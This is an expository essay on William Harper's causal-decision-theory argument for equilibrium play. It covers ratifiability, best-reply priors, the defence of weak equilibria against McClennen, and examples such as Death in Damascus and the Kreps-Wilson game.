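# William Harper's argument that causal decision theory supports equilibrium play, weak equilibria included

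## The question before Harper: why should rational players play an equilibrium?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its best-known solution is the equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Why a rational player should play an equilibrium is less obvious than this definition suggests, and theorists have argued about it since 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. William Harper, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, approached the question in the 1980s through causal decision theory, which ranks a person's options by what they would cause, not by what they are merely evidence for.

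Harper made the argument in *Causal Decision Theory and Game Theory*, a chapter on pages 25 to 48 of Harper and Skyrms's *Causation in Decision, Belief Change, and Statistics* (1988), the proceedings of a conference in Irvine. He rebuilt a classic argument that rational players will play an equilibrium, and used it to defend equilibria in which a player could do just as well by switching strategies. He also raised a new problem for describing a game by its payoff table alone.

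### Tables, trees and equilibria

Game theorists call a game's payoff table its normal form. It lists each player's strategies and the payoffs for every combination. When they use it, they assume that the players choose independently. In the example below, Row picks a row, Column picks a column, and each cell gives Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

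The numbers are utilities, which measure how much a player wants an outcome. They come from the player's preferences among gambles, as Harper's *Decisions, Games and Equilibrium Solutions* (1989) explains, and only the ratios between their differences are meaningful. If Row values three outcomes at 0, 5 and 10, she is indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and tossing a fair coin for the other two.

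A best reply is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the other player. Row's best reply to Left is Up. Against Right, Up and Down both give her 1, so both are best replies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which each strategy is a best reply to the other. (Up, Left) is a strict equilibrium because either player would lose by switching. (Down, Right) is a weak equilibrium because Row could move to Up and still get 1, though Column would lose by moving to Left.

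Weak equilibria matter, even if they look like accidents of tied payoffs here, where Down never does better than Up whatever Column does, because some games have no other kind. The examples involve mixed strategies, in which a player lets chance pick among her acts with fixed probabilities, say 60% heads and 40% tails. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both players choose a definite side, the loser would want to switch, so the only equilibrium has both players randomizing evenly. But if Column randomizes evenly, Row wins half the time with heads, with tails, or with any mixture of the two, so this equilibrium is weak. More generally, a strict equilibrium never involves mixing, as van Damme notes in *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002). Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium therefore depends on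 weak ones, and an argument for equilibrium play that covered only strict equilibria would not apply to matching pennies.

A game tree, or extensive form, gives a fuller description than a table. It shows who moves when and what each player knows when moving. Whether choices in a table are independent depends more on what the players know than on when they move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a simple tree. The first player moves at one node and the second at one of two later nodes, but the second player cannot tell which of the two he has reached. Even if he moves an hour later, the game counts as simultaneous as long as he has learned nothing about the first move.

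### The indirect argument

The definition of an equilibrium does not explain why rational players should play one. Row's best reply depends on what Column will do, and Column's on what Row will do, so neither has an obvious place to start. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued indirectly. They assumed that a satisfactory theory of rational play exists, that it picks out one strategy for each player, and that both players know it. They then asked whether each player, expecting the other to follow the theory, would still want to follow it. If either would not, the theory is self-defeating and cannot be right. Nash stated a similar requirement in a passage that van Damme quotes, writing that a player's knowledge of the prediction "should not lead him to act out of conformity with the prediction."

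Suppose the true theory recommended Up to Row and Right to Column in the table. Column, knowing this, would expect Up and switch to Left, which gives him 3 instead of 0, so (Up, Right) fails. (Up, Left) passes easily. (Down, Right) also passes, but only in the sense that Row has no reason to deviate, and she has no reason to stay with Down either. A challenge that the philosopher Edward McClennen made to game theory in 1978 is based on ties of this kind.

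The indirect argument depends heavily on its opening assumption that the theory picks out one strategy for each player. Without it, we assume only that the players are rational and that this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Sugden (1991) describes that assumption as conventional in game theory, with rationality understood as maximizing expected utility. It is a weak assumption, since Van Damme shows that it allows every strategy that survives when we repeatedly strike out whatever is never a best reply. In the table we strike out nothing. Row may play Up because she expects Left, while Column plays Right because he expects Down. The result is (Up, Right), though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. So the indirect argument shows only that if there is a single rational recommendation and the players know it, it is an equilibrium.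 Risse, in *What is rational about Nash equilibria?*, concludes more harshly that the standard arguments for equilibrium play, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, fail outright or have very limited scope.

Even the conditional version needs more care than it usually gets, because of where a player's expectations come from. Von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that a player can treat the other's acts statistically, like the weather, since the other player is also following rational principles. De Bruin, in *The Logic of Game Theory*, calls this a ban on exogenous information: Row has to work out what Column will do from his interests and beliefs, including his beliefs about her. So when Row supposes that a certain strategy is the rational one for her, she also has to suppose that Column has foreseen this and replied to it. If she supposes that a different strategy is rational, she may have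 to expect a different reply. But when she asks whether she could do better by switching, she has to hold Column's reply fixed. If it changed with her switch, she would not be testing whether her strategy is a best response to his. A decision theory that supports the indirect argument has to allow both steps.

### Evidence and effect

Decision theorists rank acts by expected utility. To calculate it, they multiply the utility of an act's outcome in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then add the results. They disagree about which probability to use when an act is evidence of a state it does not cause. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if they predicted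 that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains $1 million, but taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the prediction was.

Evidential decision theory uses the probability of the state given the act, and so favours taking one box, while causal decision theory uses a probability that tracks the act's influence on the state, and so favours taking both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts that in 1978 Allan Gibbard and Harper distinguished an act's value, V, which is how good the act is as news, from its utility, U, which is how well it serves the agent's ends.

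Newcomb's predictor is an odd creature, and one might hope that ordinary games never raise the issue. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, showed that they do, with this game:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| **A2** | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

Column's best reply to A1 is B1, and his best reply to A2 is B2. Suppose Row is sure that Column will make a best reply to whatever she chooses. Her probability for B1 given A1 is then 1, and so is her probability for B2 given A2. The evidential values follow at once:

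V(A1) = 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 3

V(A2) = 0 × 10 + 1 × 2 = 2

By this count Row should choose A1. But A2 pays her more than A1 against B1 (10 to 3) and more against B2 (2 to 0). In causal terms the comparison is

U(A1) = 3 × P(B1)

U(A2) = 10 × P(B1) + 2 × P(B2)

and A2 comes out at least 2 ahead whatever probabilities Row gives to Column's acts. The only equilibrium of the game is (A2, B2), so Row's evidential reasoning leads her away from the standard solution. This doesn't happen in every game with a dominant act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, the best reply is always to defect. Row's own choice then tells her nothing new about Column, and Harper notes that both theories give the same advice.

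Harper argues that Row can use P(B1) in the causal sum even when she is certain that B1 goes with A1. He treats each of Column's mixed strategies as a hypothesis about chances, for instance that Column plays B1 with chance 0.7 and B2 with chance 0.3. Because the normal form makes the players' choices independent, those chances are the same whichever strategy Row adopts. Row does not know which hypothesis is true, so her probability for B1 is an average of the chances, weighted by how likely she finds each hypothesis. Learning that she will choose A1 may shift all her weight onto the hypothesis that Column plays B1 for certain. But it cannot change the chances within any hypothesis, and those chances are what matter for judging what an act would achieve.

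An evidentialist will object that Row is sure two of the four cells will never occur, so she is really choosing between 3 and 2. To cross out the cells, Harper replied, Row would need to know that the chance of B1 given A1 is 1 and that the chance of B2 given A2 is 1, and independence rules that out. There is a game in which 3 and 2 are the right numbers to compare, but it has a different tree: Row moves first, and Column sees her move before replying. (Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits Walliser with connecting evidential value to Stackelberg equilibrium, the standard solution for a player who commits first.)

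This will not convince someone who thinks one-boxers are right because they end up richer, and Rows who choose A1 against perfect best-repliers do end up with 3 instead of 2. For the present question, Harper does not need to convince them. Someone who wants to defend (A2, B2) as the rational outcome, while letting Row be certain of a best reply, needs a theory, such as causal decision theory, on which that certainty gives Row no reason to choose A1.

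### Ratifiable choices

There is still the first half of the indirect argument, in which Row supposes that she will follow a recommendation and considers what Column would then do. For this Harper borrowed an idea from Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* is the main source of evidential decision theory. Cases like Newcomb's problem had persuaded Jeffrey that evidential value sometimes picks the wrong act, and in the second edition, in 1983, he added a further requirement. A rational choice should be ratifiable: the act should still look best to the agent on the supposition that she has finally decided on it. By Skyrms's account Jeffrey's system contained no precise definition of the idea. Harper gave it a causal one. Write U_A(A') for the causal utility of an act A', worked out with the beliefs the agent has when she supposes that she chooses A:

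U_A(A') = Σ_i P(B_i | A) × U(A', B_i)

The sum runs over Column's possible acts B_i. A is ratifiable if U_A(A) is at least U_A(A') for every alternative A'.

For Harper's game the calculation is short.

| Row supposes she chooses | so she expects | utility of A1 | utility of A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | B1 | 3 | 10 |
| A2 | B2 | 0 | 2 |

If Row supposes that she chooses A1, she expects B1. Against B1, A1 would get her 3 and switching to A2 would get her 10. So U_A1(A1) = 3 and U_A1(A2) = 10, which means A1 is not ratifiable. A2 is ratifiable, because U_A2(A2) = 2 and U_A2(A1) = 0.

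The formula combines two kinds of supposition, and Harper argued that game theory needs both. Row first supposes that she chooses A and treats that choice as evidence, reasoning back from it to what Column must have expected and how he will have replied. Philosophers call this backtracking. She then supposes, without backtracking, that she switches to A', so her act changes while Column's stays as it was under the first supposition. If she backtracked at both steps, she would be comparing 3 with 2 again, and A1 would pass. If she backtracked at neither, she would learn nothing about Column from supposing that she chooses A, and the test would only require her to pick whatever has the highest causal utility on her present beliefs.

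Harper made ratifiability a condition on rational choice. On his theory, an agent should choose, from among her ratifiable acts, one with the highest causal utility on her present beliefs. If no act is ratifiable, the theory yields no recommendation. This condition can exclude the act that currently looks best. Harper's reason for it was that an agent who commits herself to an unratifiable act gains evidence that the commitment is a mistake. Skyrms supports the condition by showing that if an agent picks a ratifiable act and updates her beliefs on having picked it, the act has maximal causal utility on her updated beliefs. Wlodek Rabinowicz defended maximizing utility without the restriction.

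Some problems have no ratifiable act until we allow mixed strategies. In Death in Damascus, which Harper recast as a game, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor of his choice, waits in one of the two cities. Meeting Death has utility -100 and escaping has utility 0. Whichever city the man supposes he will choose, he expects Death there and would rather be in the other. Harper's answer was to let the man toss a fair coin, assuming that Death can predict the choice of this mixed strategy but not how the coin lands. If the man then thinks Death equally likely to be in either city, tossing the coin has an expected utility of -50 and is ratifiable. But staying or fleeing without tossing the coin would also have an expected utility of -50.

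## Harper's derivation and his defence of weak equilibria, 1986 to 1988

If tossing the coin does no better than staying in Damascus, it is hard to see why tossing it should be rationally required. McClennen's 1978 challenge to game theory starts from ties like this one. Gibbard (1992) explains the puzzle in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*. In many games the only equilibrium is a weak one in mixed strategies. By the standard of expected utility, if the mixture is rational, then so is every act it might lead to and every other mixture of those acts. Yet in game theory the player is required to adopt one mixture, with exact probabilities.

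A player who maximizes expected utility will mix only acts that tie. A mixture's expected utility is an average of the utilities of the acts in it, so if one act did better than the others, the player would gain by dropping the others. McClennen meant his argument to show that game theory is inconsistent with the decision theory it is based on.

In a note to his 1986 paper, Harper wrote that the 1988 chapter, then a manuscript, answers McClennen by showing how best-reply reasoning can support commitment to a weak equilibrium. This reconstruction is based on the 1986 paper and Harper's later statement of the same test in *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993), not on the text of the chapter.

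### The test

Harper's test turns the indirect argument into a calculation. Row believes that the game has a solution and that both players will do their part in it. She supposes that a strategy X is her part, and so expects Column to make a best reply to X. Harper calls her beliefs a best-reply prior if, whatever strategy she supposes choosing, she gives positive probability only to Column's best replies to it. She then asks whether X is ratifiable under such a prior. If X is not ratifiable under any best-reply prior, it cannot be her part of the solution.

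The small table from the start of the previous section shows why the test asks for *some* best-reply prior.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Row supposes that she plays Down, Column's only best reply is Right. Down and Up both give her 1 against Right, so Down passes the test. Row has two best replies to Right, Up and Down. Let p be the probability that Column gives to Up when he supposes that he plays Right. Right is then worth 1 − p to him and Left is worth 3p, so Right is ratifiable if p is at most 1/4. Right passes because some best-reply priors meet this condition, and the test should reject only strategies that no best-reply beliefs could support.

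### Why the survivors are the equilibrium strategies

When the payoff table contains all the strategic information in a game, the strategies that pass are exactly those that belong to some equilibrium. Harper states this result and cites a 1991 paper for it. The proof for two players takes only a few lines.

In an equilibrium (X, Y), Y is a best reply to X, so Row can hold a best-reply prior that makes her certain of Y when she supposes X. X is also a best reply to Y, so no alternative beats it under those beliefs, and X passes.

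Now start with a strategy X that some best-reply prior ratifies. Given X, Row may spread her beliefs over several strategies Y_1, Y_2 and so on, with probabilities w_1, w_2 and so on, and each of these strategies is a best reply to X. Let Y be the single mixed strategy that plays Y_1 with chance w_1, Y_2 with chance w_2, and so on. Column's expected utility from Y against X is an average of what he gets from the Y_j. Each of them gives him the most he can get, so Y does too, and Y is also a best reply to X. For Row, being unsure which Y_j she faces comes to the same thing as facing Y:

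U_X(X') = Σ_j w_j × U(X', Y_j) = U(X', Y)

Since X is ratifiable, U(X, Y) is at least U(X', Y) for every alternative X'. So X is a best reply to Y, Y is a best reply to X, and (X, Y) is an equilibrium.

In the table, if Column gives Up a probability of 0.2 when he supposes that he plays Right, his beliefs match a mixture in which Row plays Up 20% of the time. That mixture and Right form an equilibrium, because Row gets 1 from either act and Column gets 0.8 from Right but 0.6 from Left.

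The proof works only for two players. With a third, Column's best reply to X also depends on what the third player does, so Row has to consider pairs of replies. Averaging then fails, because her beliefs about the two players may be correlated in a way that no pair of independent mixtures can match. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, raises the question of whether to allow such correlation in a player's beliefs.

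Suppose, for example, that Column and a third player care only about making the same choice, left or right, while Row's payoffs are these:

| | Both left | Both right | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Bet left** | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Bet right** | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Row is sure that the other two players will match, but thinks left and right equally likely. Passing is then worth 2 and either bet is worth 1.5, so passing is ratifiable. But it is not part of any equilibrium. If the others both go left or both go right, Row should bet on the side they choose. The others' only other equilibrium is for each to toss a fair coin. They then fail to match half the time, and passing is worth 1 while either bet is worth 1.75.

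### The reply to McClennen

Death in Damascus becomes a two-player zero-sum game if Death gains whatever the man loses. Suppose the man stays in Damascus with probability 0.6. Death's best reply is to wait in Damascus for certain. The mixture is then worth 0.6 × (−100) = −60 to the man, while going to Aleppo would be worth 0, so the mixture is not his best reply. The same reasoning rules out staying in Damascus for certain and every other mixture that favours Damascus. With the cities reversed, it rules out everything that favours Aleppo.

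Only the even mixture remains. Death does equally well against it in either city, so the man can believe anything about where Death is and still accept that Death replies best. If he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, all his options tie at −50, so no option beats the even mixture and it passes.

The tie remains, but under Harper's rule the man maximizes causal utility only among his ratifiable options, and the options tied with the coin are not ratifiable. Staying is worth −50 only while he supposes that he will toss the coin. Once he supposes that he will stay, he expects Death in Damascus, so staying is worth −100 and leaving is worth 0. The coin is the only ratifiable option, so he does not need to break the tie.

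Harper's answer works only for someone who accepts ratifiability as a condition on choice. Rabinowicz did not, and could still ask what is wrong with choosing any of several options that are all valued at −50. The answer shows why a man who expects to toss the coin cannot settle on staying instead, since Death would have foreseen that decision. It does not show that he would lose anything by staying when he expects to toss. Gibbard still finds weak equilibria strange.

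Harper also suggested where the mixture might come from if the man has no coin. He borrowed a model from Skyrms in which a person deliberates in stages. The man leans towards staying, takes this as evidence that Death is in Damascus, recalculates, and leans back towards Aleppo. He ends up at a probability of one half for each city. If his reasoning shapes his intentions, Harper argued, he has turned himself into a chance device, and if forced to choose at that point he would carry out the even mixture.

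### Five more for staying

Now suppose that staying lets the man visit his mother, which is worth 5 to him whether or not Death finds him.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | −95 | 5 |
| **Leave** | 0 | −100 |

Evidential decision theory now recommends staying, since −95 is better than −100. Reed Richter took this as a point in its favour. On Harper's theory staying is still unratifiable, and the extra 5 does not change the probabilities in the mixture. If the man stays with chance x, Death gets 95x by waiting in Damascus and 100(1 − x) − 5x by waiting in Aleppo. These are equal when x is one half. At any other x Death has a single best reply, and the man would want to avoid it. So under best-reply beliefs the even mixture is again the only ratifiable option, now worth −47.5. The extra 5 does change the belief that supports the mixture, because staying and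 leaving now tie only if the man thinks there is a 52.5% chance that Death is in Damascus.

The answer changes if Death copies the man's probabilities instead of playing a best reply to them. Suppose that when the man stays with probability x, he thinks Death is in Damascus with probability x. The even mixture is then no longer stable, because when x is 50%, staying is worth −45, while the mixture is worth −47.5 and leaving −50. The only stable point is to stay with probability 52.5%, which is also worth −47.5.

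Harper's 1986 paper gives one half both for the equilibrium of this game and for the point where the wavering deliberator gets stuck. One half is right for the equilibrium, but the deliberator's beliefs about Death follow his own leanings, so he should get stuck at a 52.5% chance of staying in Damascus. The slip is small, but it shows how much the derivation depends on best-reply beliefs. Death's best reply to that 52.5% chance is to wait in Damascus for certain, not to copy him. So a mixture can be ratifiable under copying beliefs and belong to no equilibrium.

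Copying beliefs are useful for showing that a ratifiable act exists. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proves that one always exists if randomizing does not itself lower the agent's utility and her beliefs given a mixture are the matching mixture of her beliefs given each act. He also gives a case where the condition on beliefs fails. A predictor hides $1,000 in whichever of two boxes he expects the agent not to choose, unless he expects her to randomize, in which case he always uses the red box. If she decides to randomize, she should be nearly sure that the money is in the red box, whatever chances she sets. The condition instead requires her to be less confident that the money is in the red box the more likely she is to choose it.

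### What the restriction costs

Harper himself called the restriction to ratifiable options radical, and an example he took from Skyrms shows why. A very good predictor puts money under three shells based on which one he expects the agent to pick. The payoffs are in dollars.

| | Predicts shell 1 | Predicts shell 2 | Predicts shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shell 1** | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shell 2** | 0 | 10 | 200 |
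| **Shell 3** | 0 | 100 | 20 |

The only ratifiable choice is shell 1, which has ten cents under it. But one of the other shells has a higher expected utility unless the agent is more than 99.86% sure that the predictor expects shell 1. Harper again responded by allowing mixtures. If the agent's beliefs given a mixture are the mixture of her beliefs given each shell, then choosing shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is ratifiable and worth about $73.

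Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, accepted that this works but asked what happens when the agent cannot randomize, or faces a heavy penalty for doing so. Harper's rule then has her take the ten cents, and in Death in Damascus it gives no advice. Harper regarded cases with no ratifiable option as pathological. That response may be too quick for a general theory of choice, but the problem does little to weaken the argument about equilibrium, because game theory already lets every player use mixed strategies freely.

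Weirich's other objection matters more for games. In an example called the Nice Demon, a predictor rewards the agent for doing what he predicted, with 1 for option A and 2 for option B. Both options are ratifiable, and B is plainly better. Under Harper's rule, the agent chooses between them using her beliefs just before she decides, so she should take A if she thinks the demon has probably predicted A. Weirich argued that those beliefs are out of date because they leave out what she would learn from the decision itself.

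### Equilibrium strategies without an equilibrium

In a game with several equilibria, both players' strategies can pass Harper's test without the pair being an equilibrium. Bernheim discusses an example from Thomas Schelling, in which two people have to meet in New York and cannot communicate. Locals tend to go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building. Each player gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not. Three strategies pass the test: going to the station, going to the Empire State Building, and an even mixture of the two.

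If a local plays the game with a tourist and each knows the other's habits, the local may think it 60% likely that the tourist will come to the station, while the tourist thinks it 60% likely that the local will come to the tower. By Harper's rule, the local goes to the station and the tourist goes to the tower. They miss each other even though each has chosen a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium.

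The same thing can happen when the two players think exactly alike. Richter had used the following game against causal decision theory.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| **A2** | 100, 100 | −1000, −1000 |

Richter assumed that each player expects the other to do the same as she does. On that assumption, he thought A1 was the sensible choice because it avoids the loss of 1,000, but A1 is unratifiable. Harper replied that the right choice is to play A1 with a probability of about 92.4%. If the other player does the same, this is worth 16.8, more than the 10 they get when both play their first act for certain.

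Best-reply beliefs give a different result. The best reply to A1 is B2 and the best reply to A2 is B1, so A1 and A2 both pass, as does the mixture. Suppose each player initially thinks the other is equally likely to do either act. A1 is then worth 55 to Row and A2 is worth −450, so Harper's rule selects A1. Column reasons the same way and plays B1. They get 10 each, and either would have got 100 by switching alone.

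In two-player zero-sum games this cannot happen, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. The problem therefore does not affect Harper's treatment of Death in Damascus. In other games, we must assume that both players have the same solution in mind to conclude that their equilibrium strategies form an equilibrium.

### Must the other player have foreseen the choice?

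McClennen also objected to the idea that the other player foresees one's choice at all. If Row may assume this, he argued, she may as well choose as if she moved first and Column watched. In a game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, both would then drive straight on and crash.

Gibbard replied that the assumption does not lead to that conclusion. The indirect argument compares X with its alternatives against the same reply, the best reply to X. The reckless driver instead compares driving on while the other driver swerves with swerving while the other driver goes straight. Gibbard compared the driver's reasoning to a quiz in which someone good at arithmetic has won $58 and $67, but will get the money only if he names the right total. He can reasonably think that if he is going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130. But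 it would be silly for him to write down $130 because he wants the extra $5.

Bernheim's objection is harder to meet, because he denies that a rational player has to expect the other to have foreseen her choice. On his view, rationality requires only that a choice be "justifiable by an internally consistent system of beliefs", and the beliefs may be mistaken. He describes a game with a single equilibrium, in which both players use their second strategy and get 3 each. But player A can also defend his first strategy, which is best if B plays his third. B's third is best if he expects A's third, A's third is best if he expects B's first, and B's first is best if he expects A's first. The chain then repeats, and no one in it has reasoned badly. If the players use only their first and third strategies and are equally good at guessing, they average 3.5 each, more than they get in equilibrium.

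Harper's test rejects A's first strategy in one step. If it is A's part of the solution, B has foreseen it and will play his own first strategy, and A would then do better with his third. Bernheim's player A instead expects B to be wrong about what he will play. So the two theories differ over what a player may believe, though both require him to maximize expected utility given his beliefs.

Harper's answer is the opening assumption of his test, that the game has a rational solution and that both players will find it and play their parts. Under that assumption, A cannot expect B to be wrong about him. Bernheim did not accept this assumption as part of rationality. He agreed that players who have talked beforehand and settled on an equilibrium will probably play it. But he argued that even a technique that always picked out one equilibrium would be a psychological hypothesis, useful only if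 players already saw that equilibrium as the obvious one. This seems right as a point about rationality alone, and it is compatible with Harper's conditional conclusion that a single solution known to both players has to be an equilibrium, and may be a weak one.

The assumption is more demanding in some games than in others. In Death in Damascus, a man who believes there is a solution can find his part of it by running the test, since only one strategy survives. In New York, the station, the tower and the coin all survive the test, so the two people need some other way to know which one to expect.

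## What a payoff table leaves out: Harper on game trees, 1988 to 1993

The proof that Harper's test picks out exactly the equilibrium strategies assumes that the payoff table contains everything strategically important. The title of his 1988 chapter announces a new problem with describing games this way. The examples below come from his 1991 and 1993 papers, which use game trees to decide between equilibria. In both examples, a weak equilibrium passes the test if Row considers only the table, but fails once she also considers the order of moves.

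### An empty threat

Row can comply with a demand (C) or defy it (D). Column can respond aggressively (a) or back down (b).

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 |

Harper took the idea for the game from Puccini's opera *Gianni Schicchi*. A family hires Schicchi to impersonate a dead relative and dictate a new will, and he leaves the best of the estate to himself. They can't expose him without exposing their own part in the fraud.

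Suppose Row knows only the payoff table. If she assumes that she will comply (C), Column gets 1 whatever he does, so a and b are both best replies, and she may be certain that he will play a. Against a, complying gives her 0.5 and defying (D) gives her 0, so C is ratifiable. It is also ratifiable under any best-reply prior that makes a at least 50% likely. (C, a) is a weak equilibrium, since Column could switch to b without lowering his payoff. D is ratifiable too, because Column's only best reply to it is b, and Row then gets 1.

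Now suppose that Row moves first and Column sees what she does. If she complies, the game is over. If she defies, Column will back down, because backing down gets him 0.5 and aggression gets him 0. So when Row supposes that she complies and asks what she would get by defying instead, the answer is 1, and C therefore fails the test.

The difference lies in the second of the two suppositions in Harper's test, where Row imagines switching from X to X'. In Harper's 1986 formula she used her probability for Column's act B_j given X, because her switch could not affect what he did. The general version is

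U_X(X') = Σ_j P(X' □→ B_j | X) × U(X', B_j)

where X' □→ B_j means "if I were to do X', Column would do B_j". When the choices are independent, this reduces to the old formula. But in a tree, Row's switch may give Column a move he would not otherwise have had, and she has to consider what he would do with it. She is still not backtracking. She doesn't imagine that Column foresaw her defiance, only that he would see it.

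A strategy in a game tree is a plan for every move a player might have to make, so the payoff table can include Column's plan to respond aggressively if Row defies him. But Column would still have to carry out that plan when the time came. If he could bind himself beforehand, perhaps by setting a machine to respond for him, Row would be right to comply. The table is the same with or without the machine, although Row should act differently in the two cases.

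Game theorists already had a reason to reject the threat. Van Damme explains in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (1991) that the economist Reinhard Selten used a similar example in 1965 to argue that some Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing. Selten required a solution to be an equilibrium in every part of the tree that could stand as a game by itself. After Row defies, the rest of the tree is a game in which one player makes one decision, and a is the wrong choice. Harper also rejects the threat, but he argues from what Row should expect from defying.

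### When the second player has to guess

The other game comes from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson.

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | 3, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **R** | 2, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Row moves first, and A ends the game. If she plays L or R, Column gets a move, but he can't tell which of the two she played. His move therefore doesn't begin a separate game, so Selten's requirement doesn't help here.

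R fails Harper's test because Column's best reply to it is r, which leaves Row with −1 when she could have had 1 from A. L passes because Column's best reply to it is l, which gives Row 3, the most she can get.

Judged by the table alone, A also passes. Column is indifferent between l and r if Row plays A, so Row can give r any probability q. L is then worth 3 − 5q to her, and R is worth 2 − 3q. If q is at least 0.4, neither is worth more than the 1 she gets from A.

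In the tree, q is no longer a free choice. Row has to ask what Column would do if he got a move. Column would choose l if he thought L more likely than R. Harper argues that Column would be certain of L, since it is the only strategy that both gives him a move and passes the test. Column would then play l, and Row would get 3 by switching from A to L, so A fails. That leaves (L, l) as the only solution.

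Mixed strategies do not change this. If Row mixes A and L, Column's best reply is l, and Row would then do better with L alone. R can be ruled out of any mixture because Row would always gain by playing L with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4 instead. That mixture is worth 2.2 against l, where R is worth 2, and −0.8 against r, where R is worth −1.

Kreps and Wilson's own solution, sequential equilibrium, is more permissive. Each player has beliefs about where in the tree they might be and chooses the best act given those beliefs. Column may believe that an unexpected move was probably R, in which case he would play r and Row would be right to choose A. Harper's argument, which rules out that belief, resembles what van Damme calls forward induction, the idea that a player's past moves may signal what she intends to do next.

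The argument has a weak point, though. When Row tests A, she supposes that A is her part of the solution. If Column then gets a move, he has just seen her depart from the rational choice, and it isn't obvious that he should interpret this as part of another rational plan. Van Damme describes a similar difficulty with assuming that players are rational at every point in a tree. In his example, player 2 can end the game immediately with 4 for each player, more than he could get by continuing. If he continues anyway, player 1 has little reason to expect his next move to be rational.

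This difficulty does not arise in the threat game. Column backs down because 0.5 is better than 0, whatever he thinks of Row's reasons for defying him. In the Kreps and Wilson game he has to interpret her move. He only needs to find L more likely than R, and he has some reason to, because L makes sense if Row expects l, while R is a mistake whatever she expects. But if he thinks she moved by accident, that gives him no reason to favour L.

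### Deliberating step by step

Harper developed these examples in 1993 to criticize a different account of how players reach an equilibrium. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Skyrms worked out the model of staged deliberation that Harper had used for Death in Damascus. Each player starts with probabilities for her own acts, calculates each act's expected utility, and shifts probability towards the acts that do better than her present mixture. The starting probabilities and the rule for revising them are common knowledge, so each player can reproduce the other's calculations and use the results as her new beliefs about him. Skyrms showed that the players stop revising exactly when their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium.

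Harper worked mostly with what Skyrms called the Darwin rule, which multiplies the probability of an act by its utility and divides by the utility of the present mixture:

P_{n+1}(X) = P_n(X) × U_n(X) / U_n(present mixture)

If every act in the threat game starts at probability 0.5, Column values a at 0.5, b at 0.75 and his present mixture at 0.625, so the probability of b rises to 0.5 × 0.75 / 0.625 = 0.6. Row does not move at first, because C and D are both worth 0.5 to her. Once b has risen, D looks better to her, so she starts moving towards it. By the sixth step D is at about 0.9 and b at 0.98, and the players end up at (D, b).

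Harper overstated the result when he wrote that the rule leads there from any starting point where a is not already certain. If D starts at probability 0.5 and b at 0.1, Row abandons D so quickly that Column has less and less reason to prefer b, and the process settles on C with b at about 0.16. So even this kind of deliberation can leave an empty threat in place if it uses only the payoff table.

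Skyrms also had a way to account for the game tree, by calculating Column's utilities at the point where he moves. There a is worth 0 and b is worth 0.5, and the probability of b rises to 1 in one step unless it started at zero. Harper objected that Row still has not quite settled on D after eight steps, although she has had nothing more to learn about Column since the first.

Harper's calculations for the threat game show that Skyrms's players are not simply doing gradually what Harper's test does in one step, which is to treat a player's own inclinations as evidence about the other player. Between the second and third steps, Row's probability for D rises from 0.545 to 0.624, and her probability for b rises from 0.692 to 0.782. If the change in her own inclination were her only evidence, her probability for b given each of her acts would stay fixed. The probability of b given D would then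 have to be 1.2, which is impossible.

The Kreps and Wilson game is more troublesome for Skyrms. The Darwin rule cannot handle negative utilities, so Harper rescaled the payoffs to run from 0 to 1. If Row gives equal probability to her three acts and Column to his two, A is worth 0.6 to her and L and R are worth 0.5 each. She moves towards A while L and R stay equally likely, so Column has no reason to favour l over r. He stays at 50% for each as Row goes all the way to A. They reach an equilibrium other than (L, l).

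Skyrms later proposed a rule by which players treat each round of deliberation as an observation and update by counting frequencies. From the same starting probabilities, this rule leads to the same result. Harper noted that to reach (L, l), the players would have to start with L more likely than R, or with the probability of l above 0.6. He concluded that the model needs an account of which starting probabilities are reasonable, and that this account would look much like the older approach of reasoning from the game itself.

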